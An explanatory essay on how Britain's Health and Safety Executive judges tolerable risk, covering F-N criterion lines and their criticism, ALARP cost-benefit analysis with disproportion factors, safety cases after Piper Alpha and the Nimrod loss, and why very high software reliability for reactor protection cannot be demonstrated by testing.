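The 2001 criterion is a single point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended it into a line for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. The general formula for such a line is

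$$F(N) = \frac{C}{N^a},$$

where $C$ sets the height of the line and $a$ its steepness. The guidance took $a = 1$. Since the line has to pass through 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year,

$$C = 50 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.01.$$

The line therefore allows accidents that kill 1,000 or more people at a frequency of up to $0.01/1{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The guidance put the top of the broadly acceptable band a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The transport committee had set its upper limit ten times higher than the guidance did and its "negligible" line a thousand times below that limit, so the guidance made the upper limit stricter but kept the lower line in the same place.

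The invented works passes. For accidents that kill at least 2, 10, 60 and 300 people, the line allows about 500, 100, 17 and 3.3 in 100,000 years, and the works has 452, 52, 12 and 2. If a developer built a new estate in the path of the gas cloud, so that the worst accident would kill 600 people, the line would allow only 1.7 such accidents in 100,000 years. The works would still have 2, so it would fail on the extended line, although nothing on the site had changed and the existing neighbours were in no more danger than before. It would still meet the published 50-death criterion, because the frequency of accidents killing 50 or more would be the same.

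HSE treated the limit less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. In the guidance, it called risks above the line "uncomfortably high" and told inspectors that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It expected operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily, but they could leave bigger ones until they replaced old plant. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, reported HSE's estimate that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 COMAH sites exceeded the criterion. That estimate was based on accidents that could harm 50 people, a wider category than accidents that could kill 50. Even so, Stanley and colleagues found that companies that set their own limits usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's.

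### How much worse is one large accident than many small ones?

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the allowed frequency falls as accidents get larger. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope $-a$:

$$\log F = \log C - a \log N.$$

When $a = 1$, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so deaths multiplied by frequency is the same everywhere on the line. When $a = 2$, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer. A regulator who chooses $a = 2$ treats one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

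The Netherlands chose the steeper slope, with a guide value for industrial sites of $C = 0.001$ and $a = 2$ for accidents with at least ten deaths. Dutch authorities could depart from the guide value if they justified doing so.

| Deaths, at least | British line | Dutch line | How much stricter the Dutch line is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year | 1,000 times |
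| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000,000 a year | 10,000 times |

The lower $C$ accounts for part of the gap at ten deaths, but the gap widens at higher death tolls entirely because of the slope. A frequency of 1 in a billion a year is far too low for any operating record to confirm.

Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* converts the slopes into money. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs when people die singly, then $a = 2$ makes preventing each death in a 1,000-death accident worth 7 billion. The extra weight on that accident comes to nearly 7 trillion francs. With $a = 3$ it is about 7,000 trillion, while the whole world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion. Høj thinks a regulator who worries about the wider effects of a disaster should estimate those effects directly.

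A steep slope can also divert money from other ways of saving lives. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) advised risk managers to count these "opportunity costs", including the risks that remain elsewhere because the money is no longer available.

HSE's own research gives little support for the steeper slope. O'Donnell reports that a literature review found hardly any evidence that the public objects to multiple deaths as such. People's reactions depend more on dread, blame and whether the accident seems to warn of further danger. The research concluded that regulators should consider these reactions in their decisions, but should not build a dislike of large accidents into the calculation.

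There is still something to be said for $a > 1$. Griesmeyer and Okrent point out that a society can plan for a large but steady yearly loss, whereas a catastrophe may test its ability to recover at all. The mathematics also favours a steeper line when there is no obvious maximum death toll. A plant whose curve follows the British line all the way to 1,000 deaths has an expected toll of

$$0.01\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1{,}000}\right) \approx 0.075$$

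deaths a year. This sum keeps growing, slowly but without limit, if the line continues to larger accidents, as it would for anyone who extended it to the whole human population. With $a = 2$ the sum never exceeds $1.65C$, however far the line continues.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that any such line can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. A plant fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere, so the verdict depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line:

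$$v = \max_N \frac{F(N)}{C(N)},$$

where $C(N)$ is the limit for $N$ deaths. The plant is tolerable if $v$ is at most 1.

Before the developer built the estate, the invented works had $v = 0.904$, which came entirely from the loading-bay fire. If the gas cloud over the town became 50% more frequent, expected deaths would rise from 0.024 to 0.027 a year, but $v$ would rise only to 0.906. Høj gives a starker example, of two plants that are both "just tolerable". A plant with one kind of accident that just touches the British line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, while a plant that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has 7.5 times as many.

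The inconsistency is more serious. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) demonstrates it with two systems and the line $F = 1/N$, which is far laxer than the British one but keeps the numbers simple. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and the other kills 100 people once every 100 years, so each is exactly at its limit. Since each system has its own allowance, the limit for the pair should be the sum, $2/N$, and the pair should be exactly at that limit too. But for the pair, accidents that kill ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year, and the limit for such accidents is 0.2. The pair therefore has $v = 0.55$ and appears to be well below its limit.

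If both frequencies rise by half, each system has $v = 1.5$ and fails, but together they pass because they have 0.165 accidents a year against the same limit of 0.2. An owner of two failing systems could therefore get them passed by asking the regulator to assess them together.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the expected "disutility", or average harm, from accidents. Averages can be added, so if two systems each kill one person a year on average, together they kill two a year on average. A regulator can still give large accidents extra weight under this rule, but has to decide how much.

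Defenders of F-N lines mostly reply that the lines are useful despite this fault. In 2001 HSE acknowledged that the method had drawbacks, but thought it had been helpful "in the absence of much else". O'Donnell notes that a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst considered the objection, and adds that a curve shows whether frequent small accidents or rare large ones contribute more to the risk, which an average does not show. He proposed using the lines as a first guide to a site, together with the site's expected number of deaths.

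This defence is reasonable if inspectors use the line only to decide where to look more closely. It is much weaker if a plant must close when it crosses the line, because the owner could then avoid closure by redrawing the boundaries of the assessment. HSE moved partway towards its critics' position when its COMAH guidance made expected deaths the preferred measure, because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight.

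### One site, one company or a whole industry

A limit on the frequency of accidents is incomplete until someone decides whose accidents count. Suppose that all 1,400 COMAH sites were exactly at HSE's limit. The country could then expect

$$1{,}400 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.28$$

accidents a year that killed 50 or more people, or about one every three and a half years. If the same limit applied to the whole industry and the sites shared it equally, each would be allowed only 1 in 7,000,000 a year. A limit for each company would fall somewhere between: a firm with ten sites would have to keep its total below 1 in 5,000, instead of the 1 in 500 that ten separate limits allow.

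HSE applies the limit to something close to a single site. Its definition of a major industrial activity includes a cross-country pipeline, a railway line that carries dangerous goods, or all the chemical units that one company controls in one location. A company therefore cannot claim a separate allowance for every tank, but two companies on neighbouring plots can have one each, even though the people living nearby are exposed to both risks.

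The criteria apply to the total risk from all of a site's hazards, but engineers usually assess one accident scenario at a time. Stanley and colleagues therefore want companies to set stricter targets for single scenarios. Otherwise a site with twenty scenarios, each just within the limit for 50 deaths, could exceed that limit almost twentyfold.

A steeper slope creates another opportunity for what O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". If a regulator weights accidents by the square of the deaths, a housing scheme that puts 100 people in the path of a gas cloud scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Ten schemes of 10 people, each judged alone, score $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$ in total, so a developer would get a lower total score by applying in stages.

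The transport committee tried to set a national figure by dividing the risk at Canvey by the tonnes of dangerous substances handled there, then multiplying by the tonnage for the whole of Britain. The result was a "national scrutiny level", above which the trade would deserve special study. Comparing the national risk with this level shows whether the country's trade is more dangerous per tonne than Canvey's, but the level does not cap the total risk, because it rises as trade grows. The committee could not decide whether this or any other level would be intolerable for the nation.

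HSE had the same difficulty with new buildings near hazardous plants. It assessed more than 5,000 proposals in the 15 years to 1992. HSE acknowledged in its 1992 document that each proposal would have added very little to the national risk, but that all of them together would have added significantly to it. Even so, its method for judging proposals did not explicitly consider the national total.

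## How the Health and Safety Executive has judged compliance since 2001

*Reducing risks, protecting people* began as a 1999 discussion draft that drew more than 150 responses. In the final version, HSE applied the three risk bands it had developed for nuclear reactors to every hazard at work. It wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and warned companies wanting to copy the method that they were not in a regulator's position. Stanley and colleagues found that industry widely uses the document's limits anyway. HSE (2025) has moved the document to the National Archives while it republishes the framework as web pages, and says it does not intend to change the principles.

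With the wider scope, a hazard's place in the bands now depends on both the risk to individuals and what HSE calls "societal concerns", the wider reaction the hazard provokes. In the late 1990s the yearly risk to a member of the public from gas in the home was 1 in 1,510,000, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because they were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk to save a small sum. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government made commercial providers of such activities obtain a licence, although few people had ever died this way.

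HSE kept the numerical limits from the reactor document but admitted that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 12,984 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Some workers may be in much greater danger than the average, but in most workplaces compliance depends on the duty to reduce risk rather than on the limit.

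### Good practice comes first

An inspector starts with relevant good practice, the control measures that HSE accepts as meeting the duty for a known hazard. HSE looks for them first in detailed regulations, Approved Codes of Practice and government guidance, then in the standards of bodies such as the British Standards Institution and in guidance from trade associations. An employer must do at least what good practice requires, whatever its own estimate of the risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one even if someone uses the machine for only one minute a day.

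Following good practice saves a small workshop from having to weigh risk against cost itself, a calculation the Coal Board never did. HSE assumes that whoever adopted the practice struck the right balance between the two at the time. The assumption fails if the practice is out of date, so HSE reviews its standards as knowledge and technology improve. An employer may use a different method if it protects people equally well. But if prosecutors prove that the employer did not follow an Approved Code, a court can convict unless the employer shows it complied with the law in some other way.

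When a hazard is so new or poorly studied that good practice may not exist, or when existing practice leaves too much risk, HSE looks for measures that work in comparable situations. It prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, especially where a failure would be severe. Its nuclear inspectors would not license a reactor of the Chernobyl type, because under some conditions its cooling water can turn to steam and speed up the nuclear reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. They prefer a design that becomes safer when something goes wrong over a dangerous one that relies on operators and safety systems to prevent accidents.

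In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE reduced the next step to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the first, the operator lists every measure that might help. The list is rarely empty unless the plant shuts down. The operator must then adopt each measure that looks reasonable on engineering grounds, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE expected a more thorough answer when the risk was near the top of the tolerable band than when it was near the bottom. If the risk was broadly acceptable, the operator usually needed only to show that it followed current codes and standards.

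Many of these judgements need no arithmetic. In 1993 HSE studied Pinner Fair, a street fair on the edge of London that draws about 50,000 people. HSE staff watched the fair from setting up to dismantling, compared it with similar events, and ranked the dangers on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". They did not have to estimate the yearly chance that a visitor would die. One danger was that workers took down rides while crowds were still around them. Simple changes to the fair's layout and organisation removed some hazards and greatly reduced others.

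### Costing a chemical plant explosion

For harder decisions, such as whether to make a large investment for which there is no established practice, HSE may expect a cost-benefit analysis, which puts a monetary value on both sides of Asquith's scales. HSE does not let an operator rely on such an analysis alone, or use one to argue against good practice.

The analysis requires a value for preventing a fatality, and in 2001 HSE used about £1 million, taken from road safety. If a measure reduces the risk to each of 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000, it prevents one death on average. If each person would pay £10 for that reduction, the group would pay £1 million. The figure is therefore a price for small reductions in risk across many people, and HSE stressed that it is not the value of any particular person's life. HSE doubled the figure for cancer deaths because it thought people would pay more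 to avoid them. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for each fatal injury at 2025 prices. About a quarter of that is financial cost, such as lost output, and the rest is for the loss of life itself.

HSE's standard example comes from a checklist for its inspectors. A draft of it survives in the papers of the United Kingdom Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association, as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, cause major injuries to 40 and minor injuries to 200. Analysts put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The draft used £1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a major injury and £11,000 for a minor one, so one explosion would do harm worth

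$$20 \times £1{,}250{,}000 + 40 \times £140{,}000 + 200 \times £11{,}000 = £32.8 \text{ million}.$$

The expected harm in a year is one hundred-thousandth of that, or £328. Over 25 years it comes to £8,200, which is the benefit $B$ of a measure that removes the risk completely. The sum is small because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever exploding.

Suppose that an automatic shutdown system would remove the risk and costs £50,000. That is about six times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under gross disproportion, the verdict depends on the multiplier $k$, which HSE calls the disproportion factor:

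| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend, 2004 values | Most the company must spend, 2025 values | Must it buy the £50,000 system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,200 | £11,800 | No |
| 2 | £16,400 | £23,700 | No |
| 3 | £24,600 | £35,500 | No |
| 10 | £82,000 | £118,400 | Yes |

The 2025 column uses HSE's current averages for injuries that keep people off work for at least a week (£45,600) and for less than a week (£1,300). Those categories include milder injuries than the old ones did, but this hardly affects the total because deaths make up about 96% of it.

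HSE used a factor of 10 in the example and concluded that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £82,000. An operator who wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

### Where the factors come from

The customary disproportion factors come from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. Its nuclear inspectors started from these factors, and its inspectors of chemical and other hazardous plants adopted similar rules of thumb. HSE still has no formula for deciding when disproportion is gross.

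Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting, UKOPA (2006), put the factor at "rarely" more than about 30. A factor of 30 would raise the most the chemical company must spend to £246,000. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE suggested a maximum of 10 but admitted that it was still unclear how the factor should rise with the risk. The most a company must spend can therefore vary fifteenfold, depending on whether the factor is 2 or 30, and nobody has derived either number from evidence about what people want.

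The chemical plant example shows how much discretion this leaves. The line HSE drew for chemical sites allows accidents that kill 20 or more people up to once in 2,000 years, and this explosion is 50 times rarer. If the factor rises with the level of risk, it should be near the bottom of its range here, and the company can refuse the shutdown system. But HSE chose a factor of 10 because the explosion would be so severe, and with that factor the company must buy the system. HSE's guidance includes both the level of risk and the severity of the accident as considerations, and they conflict when an accident is both very rare and very severe.

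HSE's rules for counting costs favour safety in smaller ways. In the checklist that UKOPA circulated, an operator may include installation, training, maintenance and unavoidable lost production, but not a deluxe version of the equipment where a standard one would do. It must subtract any savings the measure brings. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform does not count as lost production, because the company can sell it later. HSE also refuses to consider whether the company can afford the measure, so a struggling firm owes its workers the same protection as a rich one.

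HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future safety benefits at only 1.5%, because people value their safety more as they grow richer. Over 25 years, a yearly maintenance bill of £1,000 counts as about £16,500 today, and a yearly safety benefit of £1,000 as about £20,700. The worked example leaves out discounting, which would reduce the £8,200 benefit to about £6,800. The draft checklist advised caution about any analysis that looks more than 50 years ahead, so the method is a poor guide to harms to later generations.

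The frequency is the least certain number, because no such plant has been observed for 100,000 years. According to UKOPA's checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and a measure that fails the test by less than this is not clearly unreasonable. Suppose a better shutdown system costs £150,000, about 18 times the benefit. It fails even if the cost is allowed to be 10 times the benefit. But if the true frequency were 3 in 100,000, the benefit would triple and the system would pass easily. An operator who wants to reject it must show that the original frequency was already pessimistic.

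An uncertainty of a factor of three is manageable. But if the frequency could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the most the company must spend could be anywhere from £82,000 to £82 million, which is too wide a range to decide whether a safety measure is required.

### How limits turn into targets

Meeting a limit does not end the duty to reduce risk, but companies often turn the limits into targets for their engineers. Stanley and colleagues, consultants who work with hazardous plants, found that these targets are often poorly justified or misapplied, and sometimes set incorrectly. They saw this most often in layer of protection analysis, a simple method for deciding whether a plant needs another safety system.

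Take an invented storage tank. Its level gauge fails once in 10 years. The operator then misses the alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic valve fails to close 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in

$$10 \times 10 \times 100 = 10{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

If the company's target for this accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the engineers must add a safeguard that works at least nine times in ten, but they add nothing if the target is 1 in 10,000 a year.

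The target therefore determines what the company buys, and Stanley and colleagues describe several ways to get it wrong. Some companies apply the limit for individual risk to accidents that could kill many people, for which a limit on societal risk would be much stricter. Others try to fit individual risk onto a grid of frequency against number of deaths, which is impossible because individual risk does not vary with the number of deaths. Companies may also have forgotten where their targets came from. A wrong target leaves the plant under-protected if it is too lenient, or wastes money on an unnecessary system if it is too strict.

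Most of these cases involve choosing the wrong number. Engineers can also go wrong with the correct number if they stop once they reach it, since a cheap extra safeguard on the tank might still be reasonably practicable. The analysis shows only that the accident is rare enough to meet the target. It does not answer HSE's second question, "Why have I not done it?"

### When HSE cannot estimate the risk

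HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Analysts are ignorant when they have not thought of something that matters, and the only remedy is to consult widely and publish their thinking so that others can spot the gap. They are uncertain when they know what could happen but not how likely or how bad it is. There may be too few past failures to estimate how likely another is, or nobody may know whether the model of the failure is right. Some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that nobody can predict them. Where nobody can test the rival models, HSE has to rely on expert judgement, and the result depends heavily on how it chose the experts and dealt with their biases.

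If both the likelihood and the consequences are fairly well known, HSE uses ordinary risk assessment. As the likelihood becomes less certain, HSE gives it less weight, and in the extreme case it assumes that the accident will happen (setting $p$ to 1 in $R = p \times S$) and considers only the consequences. If the consequences are uncertain too, HSE constructs credible scenarios for them, ranging from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one. For example, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, so employers must control the chemical very strictly before the science is settled.

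Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive action. HSE's policy is to invoke the principle only when two conditions hold. First, there must be good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely and nobody has been hurt yet. Second, the evidence must be too uncertain for an ordinary assessment. A good reason could be that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or that there is a sound theoretical account of how the harm would come about, tested by peer review if necessary.

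HSE does not treat the "absence of evidence of risk" as evidence that there is no risk, but it accepts that a persistent lack of evidence may be informative if people have searched thoroughly and in the right way. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence of safety if someone has searched hard for problems. HSE also points out that learning about a danger does not reduce it. Frequent inspections may show more precisely how likely a component is to fail, but it remains just as likely to fail until someone repairs it.

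HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It also gives more weight to consequences when the harm would be severe, as in an explosion in a built-up area. HSE reads a 1993 case as support for dealing with a hazard even when nobody knows how likely it is to cause harm. Prosecutors accused the trustees of London's Science Museum of exposing passers-by to legionella bacteria from its cooling towers. The trustees argued that the prosecution had to prove actual danger to the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and held that "risks" in section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects the public, means the possibility of danger.

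HSE will also consider a ban when a risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any measure would work. In 1967, for example, the government banned 2-naphthylamine, a powerful carcinogen that turns directly from a solid into a vapour, so workers could hardly avoid breathing it. HSE will also consider a ban when society will not accept the risk, even if experts think the controls are adequate. This is partly why employers may not use workers under 18 for certain jobs in lead smelting. HSE wrote that some consequences, however unlikely, are "too extreme" for society to accept exposure to the hazard.

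Taken literally, that last remark would rule out some activities however unlikely the harm, but HSE gave no example of one. The bans it described involve substances already known to poison people or give them cancer. One of its main examples of real uncertainty is the release of genetically modified organisms, and the government imposed strict containment rules on laboratory work with modified microbes instead of banning it. A regulator could use HSE's principles to ban something whose dangers are only theoretical, but HSE described no case of this.

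The principles also don't specify how much caution is enough. Two inspectors can agree that uncertainty calls for stricter measures but disagree about whether that means adding a second valve or closing the plant. HSE wanted the degree of caution to reflect a "proper judgement" of the circumstances, and it reported the objection that planning for unrealistic worst cases exaggerates risks and wastes money. It also warned against "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to delay a decision. It responded by explaining its assumptions and consulting the people affected, which makes the judgement easier to challenge but not more precise.

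### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

Most employers can record their judgements in a short risk assessment. For some of the most hazardous activities, the law requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HSE treats this kind of regulation as a last resort because it takes so much work. The mildest version requires a company to notify HSE of the hazard, a stricter one requires a safety case, and the strictest requires a licence. Anyone planning certain high-risk activities must still get HSE's consent first.

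Reactor operators were already submitting detailed safety documents in the 1960s. After an explosion at Flixborough in Lincolnshire killed 28 people in 1974, regulations made in 1984 required operators of large chemical sites to submit safety reports. Operators of North Sea oil platforms had no such duty, although each platform housed a large fuel plant and its workers' living quarters in a single structure far from help.

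Piper Alpha was one of these platforms. Its operator was Occidental, the company that had shelved its refinery at Canvey Island. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump that handled condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and tried to start the pump under repair. Condensate leaked and exploded. The fire spread to gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 men died.

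Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990. He found serious faults in the permit system, through which the night shift should have learned of the missing valve, and in the company's preparations for a major emergency. He also criticised the regulations, many of which imposed particular solutions instead of setting objectives. An operator could comply with each regulation without working out how a fire in one part of the platform might cut off escape from another. He therefore recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and that HSE take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and regulations made in 1992 barred an installation from operating until HSE had accepted its safety case.

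Cullen thought that a safety case was mainly meant to assure the company itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily to persuade the regulator. A company usually knows its own plant better than any inspector. But the company writing the safety case also wants permission to operate.

HSE does not prescribe a format for demonstrating compliance, but its guidance for chemical sites described an approach that some operators had used. The operator lists its dangerous substances and the people they could harm, and shows that its controls at least match good practice. It identifies every major accident that could happen, chooses a representative set to study closely, and estimates how likely each one is and how many people it would kill or injure. It then considers what further measures it could take and justifies any it rejects. A team of HSE assessors decides together whether the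 argument succeeds.

### The Nimrod warning

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. It broke up, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The duct had been dangerous since engineers fitted it decades earlier, and the Nimrod's safety case should have revealed this.

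Charles Haddon-Cave QC investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but had given the Ministry the misleading impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ did not check the work properly before supporting it.

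He traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case treated it as paperwork because they thought they were documenting what everyone already knew. HSE's rule about absence of evidence should prevent this mistake. A long record without a fire showed that such fires were rare, but it did not rule out fuel reaching the duct. The safety case was the Ministry's best chance to find out whether that could happen.

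Haddon-Cave also argued that safety cases in general were often too long, written in obscure language, and produced by outside consultants with little help from the people who flew or maintained the equipment. Those writing them often assumed that a system was safe and worked backwards to prove it. He wanted shorter documents, written mainly in-house and kept up to date throughout a system's life, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for what could go wrong.

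## Reactor software and particle colliders: numerical criteria at their limits, 1987 to 2010

A careful safety case should have exposed the danger of the Nimrod's hot air duct. But even careful analysts sometimes cannot show that a risk is as low as the criteria require. This happened with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor and with an American particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth.

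### The computer that shuts down Sizewell B

The government approved Sizewell B in 1987. Its designers used a computer to detect faults and shut down the reactor, which earlier British stations had done with hard-wired equipment. The computer compares measurements such as coolant temperature with set limits. If a reading crosses its limit, the computer drops the control rods and starts the emergency pumps. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four parallel channels, two of which must agree before the system acts. A much simpler hard-wired system backs up the computer against the more common faults.

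Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail, but software doesn't wear out. A program that mishandles a certain combination of readings will do so every time until someone fixes it. Its failures look random only because nobody knows when that combination will next occur. Running extra copies of the program doesn't protect against this, because they would all make the same mistake at once.

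Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explains how reliable a reactor's protection has to be. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, and many regulators want fewer than about one radioactive release in a million years. The protection may therefore fail no more than once in 10 million demands:

$$10 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \text{ a year}.$$

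Engineers cannot justify that figure for any single system. Welbourne puts the limit at about 1 failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, because people make errors in design, manufacture and operation that defeat every channel at once. A station therefore needs two systems that work differently, so that engineers can multiply their failure probabilities. At Sizewell B the original target for the computer was 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that British nuclear guidelines never let anyone assume a better figure for safety-critical software.

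A minister told the Commons in November 1990 that HSE's nuclear inspectors would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until they had approved the safety case for the whole protection system. The inspectors wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and tests from the prototype onwards. The British Computer Society sent an open letter with suggestions. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the inspectors thought the letter raised no safety issue they weren't already addressing.

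*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that analysts examined the program's roughly 100,000 lines with a tool called MALPAS. It was the largest exercise of its type that anyone had attempted, but some of the more complex code could not be analysed. Engineers also tested the program intensively, but the test demands were not a statistically representative sample of real operation, so the results could not be converted directly into a failure probability. The experts agreed that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. The operator's case for the wider plant was then re-examined, and the weaker figure was enough.

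Keeping the original requirement would have meant relying on a number that the evidence did not support, although changing a requirement after missing it looks suspicious. The plant could accept a weaker requirement for the computer because it also had a backup. If the computer fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup once in 10,000, both will fail together only once in 10 million demands, provided that their failures are independent. But the figure of 1 in 1,000 was itself a judgement that experts reached by informally weighing several kinds of evidence.

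An official study group later reported, in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest" and that safety cases should not depend on more. The group also found ALARP hard to apply to software. One likely reason is that nobody can say how much risk another six months of code analysis would remove, so nobody can judge whether the reduction would justify the cost.

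### How many tests a small probability needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, and each demand is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ demands without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

A tester who wants to claim a failure probability below $p$ has to make the test long enough that a worse system would probably fail it. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a system exactly as bad as $p$ passes by luck. Setting $e^{-np} = \alpha$ and solving for $n$ gives

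$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3. To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the system must therefore complete about 30,000 demands without a failure.

| Claimed chance of failure per demand | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
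| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 46 million |

Canada's Darlington station has two computer-based shutdown systems, and Welbourne understood the claim for each to be about 1 in 10,000. The regulators demanded extensive extra evidence, including about 10,000 successful shutdowns in response to randomly generated faults. By the formula, 10,000 trials without a failure support a claim of only about 1 in 3,300 at 95% confidence. Other evidence, such as mathematical analysis of the code, had to support the rest of the claim.

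The formula works only if the trials resemble real use, a condition that is also hard to meet when testing AI models. For a reactor, engineers can simulate realistic faults, and after Sizewell B was licensed they ran a test on the scale needed to show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence. Tens of thousands of trials are feasible because a reactor rarely needs its protection system and each demand is short.

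A system that works continuously is much harder to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

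Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether developers could save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program good enough for the aircraft, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain after the early fixes rarely cause failures. Littlewood adds that any fix can introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor treats the corrected program as a new one and restarts the count of clean trials.

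Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer should believe after watching a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. Someone who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the typical time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the testing starts.

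That belief would need evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual kinds too weak. One is a company's record. If its ten earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is only 11 in 12. Another is having separate teams write the same program, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In experiments this helped, but the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. A third is mathematical proof, but a proof can contain an error or apply to a specification that omits something important about the real world.

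They advised designing the plant so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. Littlewood later suggested how a simple backup could support a stronger reliability claim. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any design fault. If the two are independent, the pair fails at most once in a million demands, a figure that no practical test could establish directly. The 1 in 100 figure is easier to defend for a small hard-wired device than for 100,000 lines of code.

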